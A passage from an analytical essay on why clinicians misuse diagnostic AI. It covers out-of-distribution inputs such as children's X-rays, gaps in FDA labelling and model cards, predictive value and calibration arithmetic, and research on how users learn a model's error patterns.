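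That failure was fairly harmless because the model received nothing, but a wrong description could also send a model the wrong scan. Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* that header data are often not enough to route scans, because study names vary and fields may be empty. *A Multi-Model, Pixel-Native Framework for Automated Computed Tomography Series Labeling and Characterization* describes the same problem for CT, where a single examination can produce many series of images and only some of them suit a given model.

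When routing rules send a case to a model automatically, a clinician who knows the tool's intended use can only reject the result afterwards. With triage tools, even that may come too late. If an adult tool moves a child's urgent film down the queue, as the American College of Radiology feared, the harm happens before the radiologist opens the film. To prevent this, the people who write the routing rules need to know the tool's intended use.

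### Changed equipment and poor images

A change in the software, the scanner settings or the patient's position can make an input unsuitable after a tool has worked well for years. The South Korean hospital replaced version 2 of Lunit's program with version 3 in March 2021, which raised the number of findings it could detect from three to nine. Under version 2, an unmarked film gave no information about fluid around the lungs, because the program didn't check for it. A clinician had to know which version was running to interpret an unmarked film correctly.

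Scanner settings are harder for clinicians to track. A CT scanner can divide the chest into thinner or thicker slices. In another study that Laborie and colleagues review, a commercial nodule detector for adults found 39% of children's nodules on 1 mm slices and 26% on 3 mm slices. The technologist or radiologist who sets the protocol could have prevented that drop, but a doctor on the ward who sees only the result probably couldn't.

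A patient's position is much easier to notice. The review includes a commercial program that outlines organs on head and neck scans for radiotherapy. It worked about as well in children as in adults when patients lay in standard positions. When patients of either group lay face down or rotated, its overlap with experts' outlines fell to between 0.0 and 0.1 for some organs, which means it missed them almost entirely. An age limit would not have prevented these errors. Anyone planning the treatment could see that the patient was face down, so a user who knew the program depended on position could have avoided them.

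Poor image quality is also visible, and one study gives a rough idea of how common it is. Agarwal and colleagues started with 1,000 consecutive children's chest films from ordinary practice and discarded 42 that were poor or corrupted, for instance because the child had moved. A hospital would still have needed to read those 42 films. Automatic quality checks can catch some such images.

According to Laborie and colleagues, the pneumonia study by Rollan-Martinez-Herrera and colleagues excluded films with two or more external devices, such as tubes, leads or pacemakers, over the lungs. Patients with several tubes and leads tend to be among the sickest in the hospital. A clinician can see the tubes but would have to read the study's methods to know that the published accuracy doesn't cover these patients.

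### General chatbots

A clinician who asks a general chatbot for a diagnosis usually has no medical label to consult. Zapotoczny and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the FDA had not authorised any device based on a large language model, the technology behind such chatbots. No American regulator had therefore defined which patients, images or purposes such a model was suitable for as a diagnostic device. Toro-Tobon (2026) points out in *Clinician in the loop* that risk scores in emergency departments are often unregulated too, and that hospitals often develop them locally.

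It is hard to measure how much clinicians use diagnostic AI. Seventeen percent of American physicians told the American Medical Association that they use AI for assistive diagnosis, but that figure may include users of both chatbots and regulated devices.

Clinicians have more control over what reaches the model when they use a chatbot than on any other route, because they choose what to type and which images to attach. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models will describe an image that was never uploaded, and a clinician who knew this would check the upload first. Clinicians could also leave out a photograph of a rash if they had no evidence that the chatbot reads rashes well. But they couldn't find out how many similar cases were in the training data.

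### Why there is no good count

These cases show several ways that unsuitable inputs reach models, but they don't give the share of all inputs that are unsuitable, P(U). The 42 discarded films, for example, come from one hospital and involve one kind of problem.

MAUDE, the FDA's database of reported problems with medical devices, can't provide a count of the resulting harm. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* explains that reports often leave it unclear whether the AI had anything to do with the event, and that the categories do not separate misuse from failure. One blood glucose monitor had 275 reports, of which 231 were labeled "malfunction", but many of those described user error. In one case, the user had used expired test strips.

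Unintended misuse of a diagnostic model would be even harder to find there. The person with the expired strips eventually noticed the mistake, but a clinician who never learns that a model was unsuitable for the patient has no reason to report it.

### What clinicians are told about the data

Most American labels omit age, although it is among the simplest facts they could include. Zapotoczny and colleagues found that 565 of the 948 intended-use statements (59.6%) didn't mention it. Another 224 used broad wording such as "adult patients" or "all ages", and only 22 gave both a lower and an upper age limit in numbers. The researchers used a language model to extract the statements from the FDA's documents, and people checked its output. The omissions don't break any rule, because the federal labelling regulations for devices, unlike those for drugs, contain no instructions about age.

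The word "paediatric" can mislead, because the FDA's device centre applies it to anyone under 22, whereas hospitals usually treat patients as adults from 18. Of 116 devices with a stated age range that included people under 22, 74 were labelled for people aged 18 or over.

A label that does include children is no proof that anyone tested the device on them. Brewster, Nagy and colleagues (2024), in *US FDA Approval of Pediatric Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, found 149 devices labelled for children among 876. For 28 of these, the public documents reported children in the data used to test the device. For 22 the manufacturer had tested on adults only, and for the other 99 the documents didn't say. (The total of 149 is much higher than the 42 that Zapotoczny and colleagues found, probably because they counted 102 devices with general "all ages" wording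 separately.)

These figures concern test data and public FDA documents. Brewster and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers may publish more elsewhere. The American College of Radiology has been asking manufacturers to do so since 2023 and posts their answers online for free. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications* (Kitamura, Kline and colleagues, 2025), a syllabus from four professional societies, advises users to learn a tool's intended use from its FDA labelling. It also advises buyers to check which patients the tests included, but concedes that this information is sometimes not readily available.

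In 2020 Sendak and colleagues proposed a one-page "model facts" label to give clinicians the essentials about a model. A US federal rule later applied a similar idea to software in electronic health records. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) explains that the rule, finalised in late 2023, requires developers to disclose 31 "source attributes" covering how each tool was built, validated and maintained. Healthcare Dive reports that it took effect at the start of 2025. This disclosure is called a model card, and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares it to a nutrition label.

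According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), the rule applies only to predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified health IT, meaning record systems and related software with federal certification. It covers a sepsis alert that comes with a hospital's certified record system, but probably not a chest X-ray program that the hospital buys separately.

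The federal health IT office has proposed ending the model card requirements. The National Law Review's *The HTI-5 Proposed Rules* (2026) dates the proposal, known as HTI-5, to 29 December 2025, and the office's summary, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, confirms that it would remove the requirements entirely. In August 2026 The Regulatory Review still described the change as a proposal. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation* reports that the office cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. But the requirements had been in force for only about a year when the office proposed removing them, which is little time to demonstrate utility.

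The FDA's newer guidance has not closed these gaps. Zapotoczny and colleagues note that the agency had issued broad guidance on AI devices and final recommendations on how manufacturers can update them, but no specific expectations for large language models in clinical use.

### Missing information or missing knowledge

All this supports an objection to blaming clinicians' lack of knowledge, because training cannot teach a user to recognise a limit that nobody has disclosed. The objection is most convincing for the 22 devices that were labelled for children but tested only on adults, since a clinician who read the label carefully and followed it would have been misled. Toro-Tobon makes a related complaint that relying on a clinician to review every output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

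Disclosure alone doesn't solve the problem. The stroke programs' labelling already stated their purpose when the FDA felt it had to remind clinicians of it. The same was true of the age limit on Lunit's program. A model card listing 31 attributes would be even less useful to someone who doesn't know why the training patients' age or the scanner's make matters. Experiments can test whether showing users the training data changes what they do.

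Knowing how a model learns also helps when a label omits age. A clinician with that knowledge will ask the manufacturer, as the FDA's letter recommends for the arteries in the stroke programs, rather than assume the device can be used at any age. But about 60% of the labels omit age, so clinicians would have to ask about most devices on the market, good and bad alike. A busy clinician can't contact every manufacturer, but a hospital can ask once, before it buys a device, and pass the answer on to everyone who uses it.

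## The statistical knowledge a user needs

A doctor can misread the numbers on even a complete label. Suppose a manufacturer reports 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. For a rare disease, the chance that a positive result is right may be below 10%, but a doctor could easily take it to be 90%. Such mistakes support the first half of the third premise, which holds that a clinician without statistical knowledge cannot tell when to believe a model's answer.

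### Accuracy belongs to the group tested

Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, give the example of a pneumonia model with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. When the model flags a patient, a clinician cannot tell from these figures whether that patient has pneumonia or was flagged wrongly. They accept that a model can still estimate one patient's risk, provided its inputs carry information about the disease and its scores match how often the disease is present.

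The published figures also apply to a new patient only if the patient resembles the people in the test. Toma and Yusupov mention X-rays of children's wrists, which show growth plates, the strips of cartilage where bones lengthen. Models trained on patients of mixed ages can lose most of their specificity on these films, so including some children in the training data evidently does not always prevent the problem.

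### How often a positive result is right

The positive predictive value is the chance that a patient with a positive result has the disease. It depends on the model's sensitivity and specificity and on how common the disease is among the patients tested (its prevalence). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients at three levels of prevalence, using a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

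| Prevalence | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients flagged | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 306 of 340 | 66 of 660 | 82% | 95% |
| 20% | 180 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 69% | 97% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% | 99.9% |

The first and last rows roughly match the shares of films labelled as pneumonia that Zech and colleagues found at Mount Sinai and in Indiana. A flag from this model would be right about four times in five at Mount Sinai but only one time in twelve in Indiana, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both places. The 99.9% in the last column is only a small gain, because 99% of those patients were healthy to begin with.

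Written as a formula, with p for prevalence, the calculation is

positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)).

A quicker version uses odds, the chance that the patient is sick divided by the chance that the patient is healthy. A positive result multiplies the odds by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), called the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. At 20% prevalence, the odds rise from 1 to 4 to 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. At 1% prevalence, they start at 1 to 99 and rise to 9 to 99, a probability of 8%.

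### When the calculation cannot be done

If two hospitals differ only in prevalence, a clinician who knows the local prevalence can recalculate the probability of disease. An out-of-distribution input causes a more serious problem, because sensitivity and specificity are unknown for patients like the one being diagnosed. The likelihood ratio of 9 was measured in other patients and may not apply to this one.

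If prevalence stays at 20% but specificity falls to 50% on the unfamiliar patients, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.8 and the predictive value to 31%. If sensitivity also falls to 50%, the ratio is 1 and a positive result leaves the patient's chance of disease unchanged at 20%. A model that flags healthy patients more often than sick ones has a ratio below 1, so its positive results should make a doctor less suspicious of disease. For example, the lung-sound model that Park and colleagues tested did much worse than chance on recordings from a new stethoscope.

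When a patient is unlike those the model was trained on, a clinician can't choose between 69%, 31%, 20% and something lower by arithmetic alone. Someone first has to test the model on similar patients whose diagnoses are known. Statistical knowledge still helps the clinician recognize that the published figures don't apply and that any percentage based on them is a guess.

It cannot tell the clinician which patients count as similar, though. That takes medical knowledge, such as the radiologist's familiarity with the infant thymus.

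### When a confidence score is a probability

A score of 88% means an 88% chance of disease only if the model is calibrated. To check this, a tester collects many past cases with scores near 88% and counts how many had the disease. If about 88 in 100 did, and scores at other levels match the observed rates as closely, a doctor can read the scores as probabilities for patients like those in the check.

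A high AUC does not show that a model is calibrated. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so a developer could inflate every score without changing a two-way model's AUC, as happened when the raw scores behind the softmax percentages doubled. Good calibration is not enough either. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that gives every patient a score of 1% is perfectly calibrated but does not help identify who has it.

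Calibration also depends on the group tested. Suppose a model is calibrated at a hospital where 20% of patients have the disease, and it gives a patient a score of 69%. In a clinic where the prevalence is 1%, the same findings would imply a probability of only 8%, by the calculation above. A user could make that correction if only the prevalence had changed. But if a model trained on adults reads a child's film, the user would need to check its scores against a new set of children's cases.

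### Two opinions from one image

A doctor who has settled on a likelihood ratio for the model's result still has to combine it with their own reading. Suppose a radiologist reads a chest film and puts the chance of pneumonia at 69%, or odds of 9 to 4. The model then flags the film. If its evidence were independent of the radiologist's, the likelihood ratio of 9 would raise the odds to 81 to 4, or 95%. But the model used the same film. If it responded only to the shadow the radiologist had already noticed, its flag adds nothing, and the chance is still 69% because raising it would count the shadow twice.

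Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how radiologists handle this. (This Agarwal is an economist, not the Agarwal who studied children's films. The team released a first version in 2023.) They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. Besides the X-ray, the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, the predictions of an AI model called CheXpert, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers judged these answers against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

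The experiment had three designs. In the first, 159 radiologists read different patients in each condition. In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, waiting at least two weeks before rereading a patient so that they would forget the earlier reading. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it.

CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85 on the two broad findings the researchers concentrated on and was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' average performance, although their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical history, which the AI never received, reduced the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the expert panel's answer by 4%.

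Gains and losses cancelled out in the average. The AI's predictions helped radiologists when they showed with high confidence that a finding was absent, and made radiologists worse when they were uncertain. People who used information perfectly would never do worse on average with more of it, since they could always ignore the extra information. So the radiologists must have combined the evidence incorrectly.

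To find out how, the researchers compared each radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI, which only the 68 radiologists in the second and third designs could provide. They described the change with the equation

log(odds after) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(odds before).

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, so b and d are the weights the radiologist puts on the AI's evidence and on their own. Correct updating requires both weights to equal 1 and a likelihood ratio that counts only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. Agarwal and colleagues fitted one version of the equation in which radiologists overlook the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own, and two in which they allow for it. The first version fitted far better, with b at 0.26 and d at 0.88.

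The radiologists therefore gave the AI's evidence much too little weight compared with their own, and wrongly treated the two as independent. With these weights, the radiologist who started at 69% would move to about 78% after the model's flag. That is too high if the model only responded to the same shadow the radiologist had seen, and too low if it found something wholly new.

Overlooking the overlap between the AI's evidence and the radiologist's own can even push an estimate in the wrong direction. If the AI gives 30% for a finding that appears on 10% of films, that prediction taken alone should raise the radiologist's estimate. But if the radiologist has already spotted a faint shadow, and the AI usually gives films with such a shadow 50%, the same prediction should lower it. In the experiment, when the AI's predictions lay between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their estimates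 where correct updating would have lowered them. The researchers calculated that treating the AI's evidence as independent would shift the estimate in the wrong direction in 22.5% of cases. In those cases, the AI's help moved radiologists about four percentage points further from the panel's answer.

These radiologists had more preparation than most users get. The researchers explained how CheXpert was developed, gave its accuracy for various findings, showed 50 examples of its output and told participants that it used only the X-ray. Everyone had to answer comprehension questions correctly before starting. The radiologists knew that the AI's predictions were based on the same image they were reading, but most still failed to allow for this. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists were bad at combining probabilities or misunderstood what the AI's predictions meant. A course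 in probability might correct the first problem but probably not the second.

The researchers had also left out children and poor-quality images, so the patients were fairly ordinary and the errors in combining evidence occurred on roughly the kind of film CheXpert was built for. Double counting could do more damage with an unfamiliar film. A junior doctor who mistook an infant's thymus for pneumonia might take the program's 88% as confirmation, when the same shadow had caused both errors.

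Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. Their rule uses the AI's own prediction to decide which, so it relies on confident predictions being right. That assumption is reasonable for patients like those the AI was trained on, but risky for a child's X-ray if the AI was trained on adults.

### What clinicians know about test results

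In 1978 Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and medical students about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test with a 5% false-positive rate. They asked how likely someone who tests positive is to have the disease, if nothing is known about their symptoms. The answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people the test would flag the one who is sick and about 50 who are not. According to Health Imaging, 11 of the 60 answered correctly and 27 said 95%.

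Manrai, Bhatia and colleagues (2014), in *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math*, put the same question to 61 people and got almost the same result. Fourteen were right and 27 again said 95%. Six of the 25 attending physicians and two of the ten medical students were correct, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. Many participants' explanations showed that they knew how to calculate predictive value but had handled the prevalence wrongly.

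Both samples were small, and the one in 2014 was a convenience sample from a single hospital. The question is also slightly unfair, because it doesn't give the test's sensitivity and the respondent has to assume that it is perfect. But other studies have found a similar weakness. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* cites earlier work in which clinicians often confused predictive value with sensitivity and were right only 10% of the time when the problem was given in percentages. Counting patients, as in the table above, makes the problem easier, a finding that *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* credits to Gigerenzer and Hoffrage in 1995. Even with counts, many people get the answer wrong. *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* cites a meta-analysis in which 76% of participants, who included laypeople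 as well as medical professionals, did so.

Experience probably makes up for weak arithmetic when findings are common and follow-up is quick. A radiologist who follows up a hundred flagged films and finds disease in eight of them has learned the predictive value without any formula. This can't work for the first patients after a change of scanner, and it also seems to fail for rare diseases. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* surveyed 414 family physicians in Istanbul, who had practised for 17 years on average. Their median estimate of the probability that a described patient had breast cancer, before any test, was 10%, when the evidence pointed to 0.2%. For cervical cancer the median was 5%, against 0.01%.

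A user who starts from an estimate of 10% when the true probability is 0.2% will get a badly wrong answer even if the calculation is correct. With a likelihood ratio of 9, the user would conclude that a positive result means a 50% chance of disease, when the true chance is just under 2%.

### What clinicians know about AI

Most research on clinicians' knowledge of AI relies on self-ratings. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a systematic review, found 76 studies that assessed participants' knowledge. Only ten tested it, by counting correct responses to statements about what AI is and how people use it, and the other 66 used self-ratings. The review could sort the results of 53 studies, tested or self-rated, into high and low knowledge. At least three-quarters of respondents rated high in only six of these.

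Self-ratings are weak evidence of whether doctors understand concepts such as calibration, because modest doctors may underrate their knowledge and confident ones may overrate it. The ten studies that measured knowledge did not test what a user of a diagnostic model needs to know. A person can define machine learning correctly and still mistakenly believe that a positive result from a 90% accurate model is 90% likely to be right.

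Some clinicians may lack more basic information, such as whether they are using AI at all. *Conditional Acceptance and the Optimism–Knowledge Gap*, a review of Italian research, describes a 2024 survey of 232 radiologists in Lombardy. About 36% used AI daily, 39% did not, and 25% were uncertain. A radiologist who isn't sure whether a result came from an AI tool would not know to ask about the tool's calibration.

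Newer surveys cover more people. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited gastroenterologists from 96 hospitals for *Artificial intelligence literacy and associated factors among gastroenterologists in China*. But a cross-sectional survey like this records what doctors report at one moment, without observing how they use a model, so it cannot show whether those with less knowledge make worse decisions.

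### Does ignorance lead to harm?

Very few studies connect a clinician's measured knowledge to how well they use a diagnostic model. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) comes closest. It reanalyzes the Stanford X-ray experiment to examine how well the 227 radiologists judged their own accuracy. A radiologist is well calibrated if their average confidence matches their accuracy, so one who is 99% confident on average but right 90% of the time is not.

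Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 0.49 percentage points in accuracy from the AI. That is about as large as the average gain from the AI, which raised accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%, but it is only one more correct judgement in about 200.

Martin claims only an association, and it is a fragile one. It fell just short of statistical significance when every radiologist counted equally, and well short with a more detailed measure of calibration. A radiologist could also know the limits of their own judgement without knowing statistics or how a model works.

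(The accuracy figures are themselves a lesson in reading such numbers. Agarwal and colleagues report that the same radiologists were right 73% of the time. They counted recommendations for treatment or follow-up on two broad findings, whereas Martin counted yes-or-no judgements on 15 findings, many of which were presumably easy to rule out on most films.)

Other results are evidence against a simple link between weakness and harm. In Martin's main analysis, radiologists who were less accurate on their own gained more from the AI, although an earlier study of 140 of the radiologists found no consistent relationship. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, of which 121 reported positive results. If most clinicians have poor statistical knowledge and this usually led to harm, so many positive results would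 be surprising.

That objection has some force, but less than the count suggests. A "positive" result in the review could mean faster work, satisfied users or better diagnosis, and many of the studies took place in controlled settings. Strong and colleagues found that relatively few studies examined patient outcomes or calibration. An average benefit could easily hide harm to a small number of patients unlike those the model was trained on, just as the average specificity of Lunit's program hid its errors on infants. To test the premise directly, researchers would have to measure clinicians' statistical knowledge first, then have them use a model on a set of patients that included some it was not trained for.

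## A theory of mind for a diagnostic model

A clinician could know that a program's accuracy depends on the patients it was tested on and still believe the 88% on the infant's film, because they don't guess that this program mistakes a thymus for disease. To guess that, they need a theory of mind of the model, which is the other half of the third premise.

A user can also know how a diagnostic program tends to err without understanding the statistics used to evaluate it. A radiographer who has spent years watching a program mark heart-monitor leads as disease may know which of its findings to ignore without being able to define specificity.

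### From people to machines

Psychologists test theory of mind in children with a story about a false belief. One doll puts a toy in a basket and leaves, and a second doll moves the toy to a box. When asked where the first doll will look for the toy, very young children tend to point to the box, because that is where the toy is. Older children point to the basket, because they can set aside what they know and work from what the doll believes.

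Users of a model need to do something similar. A doctor looking at an X-ray usually knows the patient's age and history, but CheXpert, the model in the Stanford experiment, received only the X-ray. To predict its output, the doctor has to reason only from that X-ray and the kind of X-rays the model was trained on. The doctor can do this without assuming that the model has beliefs.

Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, turned the idea into two tasks that researchers can score. In failure prediction, a person sees an input and guesses whether the model will answer correctly. In knowledge prediction, the person guesses the model's exact answer, right or wrong.

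### Learning one model's habits

A model nicknamed Vicki answered questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. It scored 62.2% on a standard test on which people scored 83.3%. Many of its mistakes followed a pattern. When asked for the colour of a small object, it might give the main colour of the whole picture, and it often answered "2" to questions beginning "How many". It also had no way to reject a question. If someone asked what the people in a picture were doing and there were no people, it still named an activity.

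People who had never seen Vicki at work were poor at predicting whether it would succeed. A group of 88 people paid to do small tasks online expected it to succeed on about 75% of questions. Their predictions were right 59.9% of the time, slightly below the 61.5% they would have scored by predicting success every time.

The researchers then tried training. Each participant worked with one question, such as "What color is the umbrella?", across 100 pictures. For the first 50, participants in the trained group found out immediately after each guess what Vicki had done. The last 50 were a test without feedback.

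| Task | Without feedback | After 50 examples with feedback | Using one fixed guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict success or failure | 62.7% | 75.8% | 58.3% |
| Predict the exact answer | 21.3% | 51.1% | 31.4% |

(The fixed guess is "success" in the first row and Vicki's most common answer to that question in the second.)

The second row is more relevant to out-of-distribution inputs. For that task, the researchers paired the questions with random pictures, and earlier work had found that about 79% of such pairs don't match. Most of the test pictures were therefore unlike anything in Vicki's training. People still learned to predict its answers, but they had practised on the same sort of mismatched pictures, whereas a clinician who has used Lunit's program only on adults has had no practice with infants.

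Chandrasekaran and colleagues also showed some participants either a chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers or one of two kinds of heat map showing which parts of the picture had influenced its answer. None of these aids significantly improved on feedback alone, and in some cases people did worse with them. When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns that weren't there. A small neural network trained on the full set of confidence values predicted Vicki's success or failure 81% of the time, so the values did contain useful information, but people couldn't extract it from the chart.

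The comparison of training with no training included only 28 people, none of whom took part as clinicians. Each had to learn the model's behaviour on a single question, which is far simpler than learning how a chest X-ray program behaves across ten findings.

### The error boundary

A user who could predict every failure would know the model's error boundary, the line between the inputs it gets right and those it gets wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied how people learn this line in *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2019 paper unrelated to the 2026 study of medical models with the same title. They define the boundary as a function:

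f(x, h(x)) = true if the model's answer h(x) is right for input x, and false otherwise.

The user's mental model is a second function, m(x′), which is true when the user trusts the model. The user accepts a wrong answer when m is true and f is false, and rejects a right one when m is false and f is true. x′ includes only the features the user can see. If a model's errors depend on the make of scanner and the doctor sees only the image, the doctor cannot form any m that matches f.

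In the experiment, crowd workers played a game in which they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Accepting it earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and cost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. Workers could instead press a button that gave the correct answer but earned nothing. Accepting therefore paid off on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers made the correct answers random, so workers could not learn to spot defects and could earn money only by learning when Marvin failed.

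One worker's record shows how uneven this learning can be. Marvin failed on small circles. After a costly mistake, the worker stopped trusting it on small red circles but then lost money on small blue ones. She learned to override Marvin on those too, made another mistake on a red one, and only then worked out that colour didn't matter. She made most of her wrong decisions in the first 45 rounds.

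Workers learned simple boundaries more easily. They earned less when Marvin's errors followed two rules (for example, red squares and small circles) than when the errors followed one, and their earnings generally fell as the objects had more visible features. Workers also learned the boundary better when Marvin failed only on objects covered by the rule. In three such versions of the game, Marvin failed on 100%, 85% or 70% of those objects, and the share of workers who chose correctly rose over time, eventually reaching 100%. In a fourth version, Marvin failed on 85% of the objects covered by the rule and 15% of the rest, and the share stayed close to 50%.

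The payoffs may explain part of that last result. Accepting Marvin's answer outside the rule earned an average of only 1 cent in the fourth version, compared with 4 cents in the others, so even a worker who knew the rule had little reason to accept. But the researchers had 25 workers in each condition and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, which probably makes learning look easier than it was.

The errors of Lunit's program resemble Marvin's in the fourth version. The rule is simple, since it involves only age, but the program also makes some errors on older children's films, and about three-quarters of its results for children aged two or under are right. If the errors are independent, the program has about a 24% chance (0.75⁵) of being right on the first five infants a doctor sees, and that doctor would have learned to trust it on infants. Marvin's players also found out at once whether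 they had been right, while a doctor on a ward may find out days later or never.

### Mistaking the model for a colleague

Without that kind of feedback, people have to generalise from the few answers they have seen, and the guide they know best is their experience with other people. A colleague who reads difficult chest films well can surely read easy ones, because doctors learn what a normal chest looks like before they learn the subtle diseases. A model doesn't learn in that order. Lunit's program caught nearly all the collapsed lungs in the South Korean study but failed on a healthy infant.

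A model can also make different kinds of errors from a person. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* notes that radiologists tend to overlook subtle abnormalities or misclassify ambiguous ones, but rarely report findings that don't exist. A senior doctor used to checking juniors' reports for missed findings might not think to check whether a reported finding exists. It is hard to be more specific because, as Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, research had mostly estimated difficulty for people and for AI separately.

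In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people generalise about language models. Respondents estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 tasks. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions produced no change. The changes people did make were fairly predictable, and a wrong answer was more likely to change an estimate than a right one.

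They use an example to show why a more capable model can do worse in practice. One model answers every arithmetic question correctly but can't answer any other kind. A second also answers multivariable calculus questions, but fails on easier single-variable ones. A user works out that the first model can only do arithmetic and uses it only for that, so it is always right. The same user sees the second model handle multivariable calculus and trusts it with all mathematics. If the user asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it is right only two-thirds of the time.

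Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the performance of eight language models. GPT-4 fitted expectations best for a user willing to rely on a model when more than 50% confident in it, but worst for a user who insisted on 99% confidence, as a doctor might. This ranking is less persuasive than the calculus example because the differences at 99% were tiny, with scores from 0.379 to 0.392, all eight models are now old, and the expectations came from a statistical model of the survey answers, not from people who had used those models.

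People may be even less cautious with a machine than with a colleague. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 crowd workers estimated how a partner, either another person or a language model of similar accuracy, would score on sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. Participants expected the AI's abilities to be much more alike across the four topics than a person's, even after they had seen its actual scores. After 16 sets with feedback, they still estimated scores about 0.6 points higher for the more accurate AI partners than for equally accurate people. Most doctors would readily accept that a colleague is good at reading chest images and poor at reading wrist images. If they also expect an AI's abilities to be more uniform than a person's, they will be slower to accept this of a program.

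A more recent experiment, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), found less sign of the colleague mistake. In it, 577 American adults saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, with its errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, but this difference was not statistically significant. If people firmly believed that anyone who fails an easy task will fail a hard one, the gap should have been bigger. Perhaps the public is getting used to AI's odd failures, but participants also saw a summary of the error rate before bidding, and some may have based their bids on that.

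### What clinicians report

Clinicians who use a tool every day seem to form a theory of mind of it. *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong, 2026) reports interviews with 10 AI experts and with 11 radiologists in Thailand who each had four years' experience of AI for chest X-rays. The radiologists said they had learned the systems' typical errors, such as mistaking nipple shadows, heart-monitor leads or bone for disease, and checked those findings more carefully. They didn't feel they needed to understand the algorithms, but they wanted to know what a system had learned to detect and where it was weak. The systematic review *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* also lists knowing when a model makes errors among health professionals' needs.

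Some interviews suggest gaps in these mental models. One AI expert warned that a high confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heat map marks the right place. A radiologist compared the AI to a friend who helps with the diagnosis, and said that if it flagged the area she was already concerned about, "then we're done". Her reasoning is flawed because, as *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains, a second reader improves safety only if it doesn't fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

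These are self-reports, and Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong did not test whether the radiologists could predict a system's output. The habits the radiologists described also concern ordinary films, where the same errors recur often enough for a reader to learn them. A radiologist who reads about 30 chest films a day, as these did on average, will soon notice that a program misreads monitor leads, but may go years without seeing it misread a rare disease. Doctors new to the tool haven't learned even the common errors. One of the radiologists thought newly graduated doctors were more likely to trust the AI's output without question.

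A user may not always need to understand the model. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) studied novices who diagnosed cancer cases with an AI's advice. The group of 80 who had the AI for the first 15 cases diverged from its advice by an average of 0.756 when it was wrong and 0.138 when it was right. The paper concludes that they had developed a mental model of the diagnostic task. In other words, they rejected wrong answers because they had some idea of what the right answer looked like, without having to predict where the AI would fail. The radiologist in the South Korean study recognised the thymus in the same way.

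Clinicians who use a model because they can't judge the answer themselves can only estimate how likely the model is to be right about this kind of patient.

### Is "theory of mind" the wrong phrase?

A diagnostic model is a long series of multiplications and additions, and talking about its mind could encourage clinicians to make the mistake of treating it as a colleague. Designing it to seem like one could do the same. Xie, Chen and Gao (2019), in *Outlining the Design Space of Explainable Intelligent Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, suggest that doctors will find a system more explainable if it "thinks like" a doctor. They didn't test this hypothesis, as their interviews with six doctors were about how doctors use patients' data. Even if it is true, a doctor who can easily follow a program's reasoning may assume that the program fails where a doctor would.

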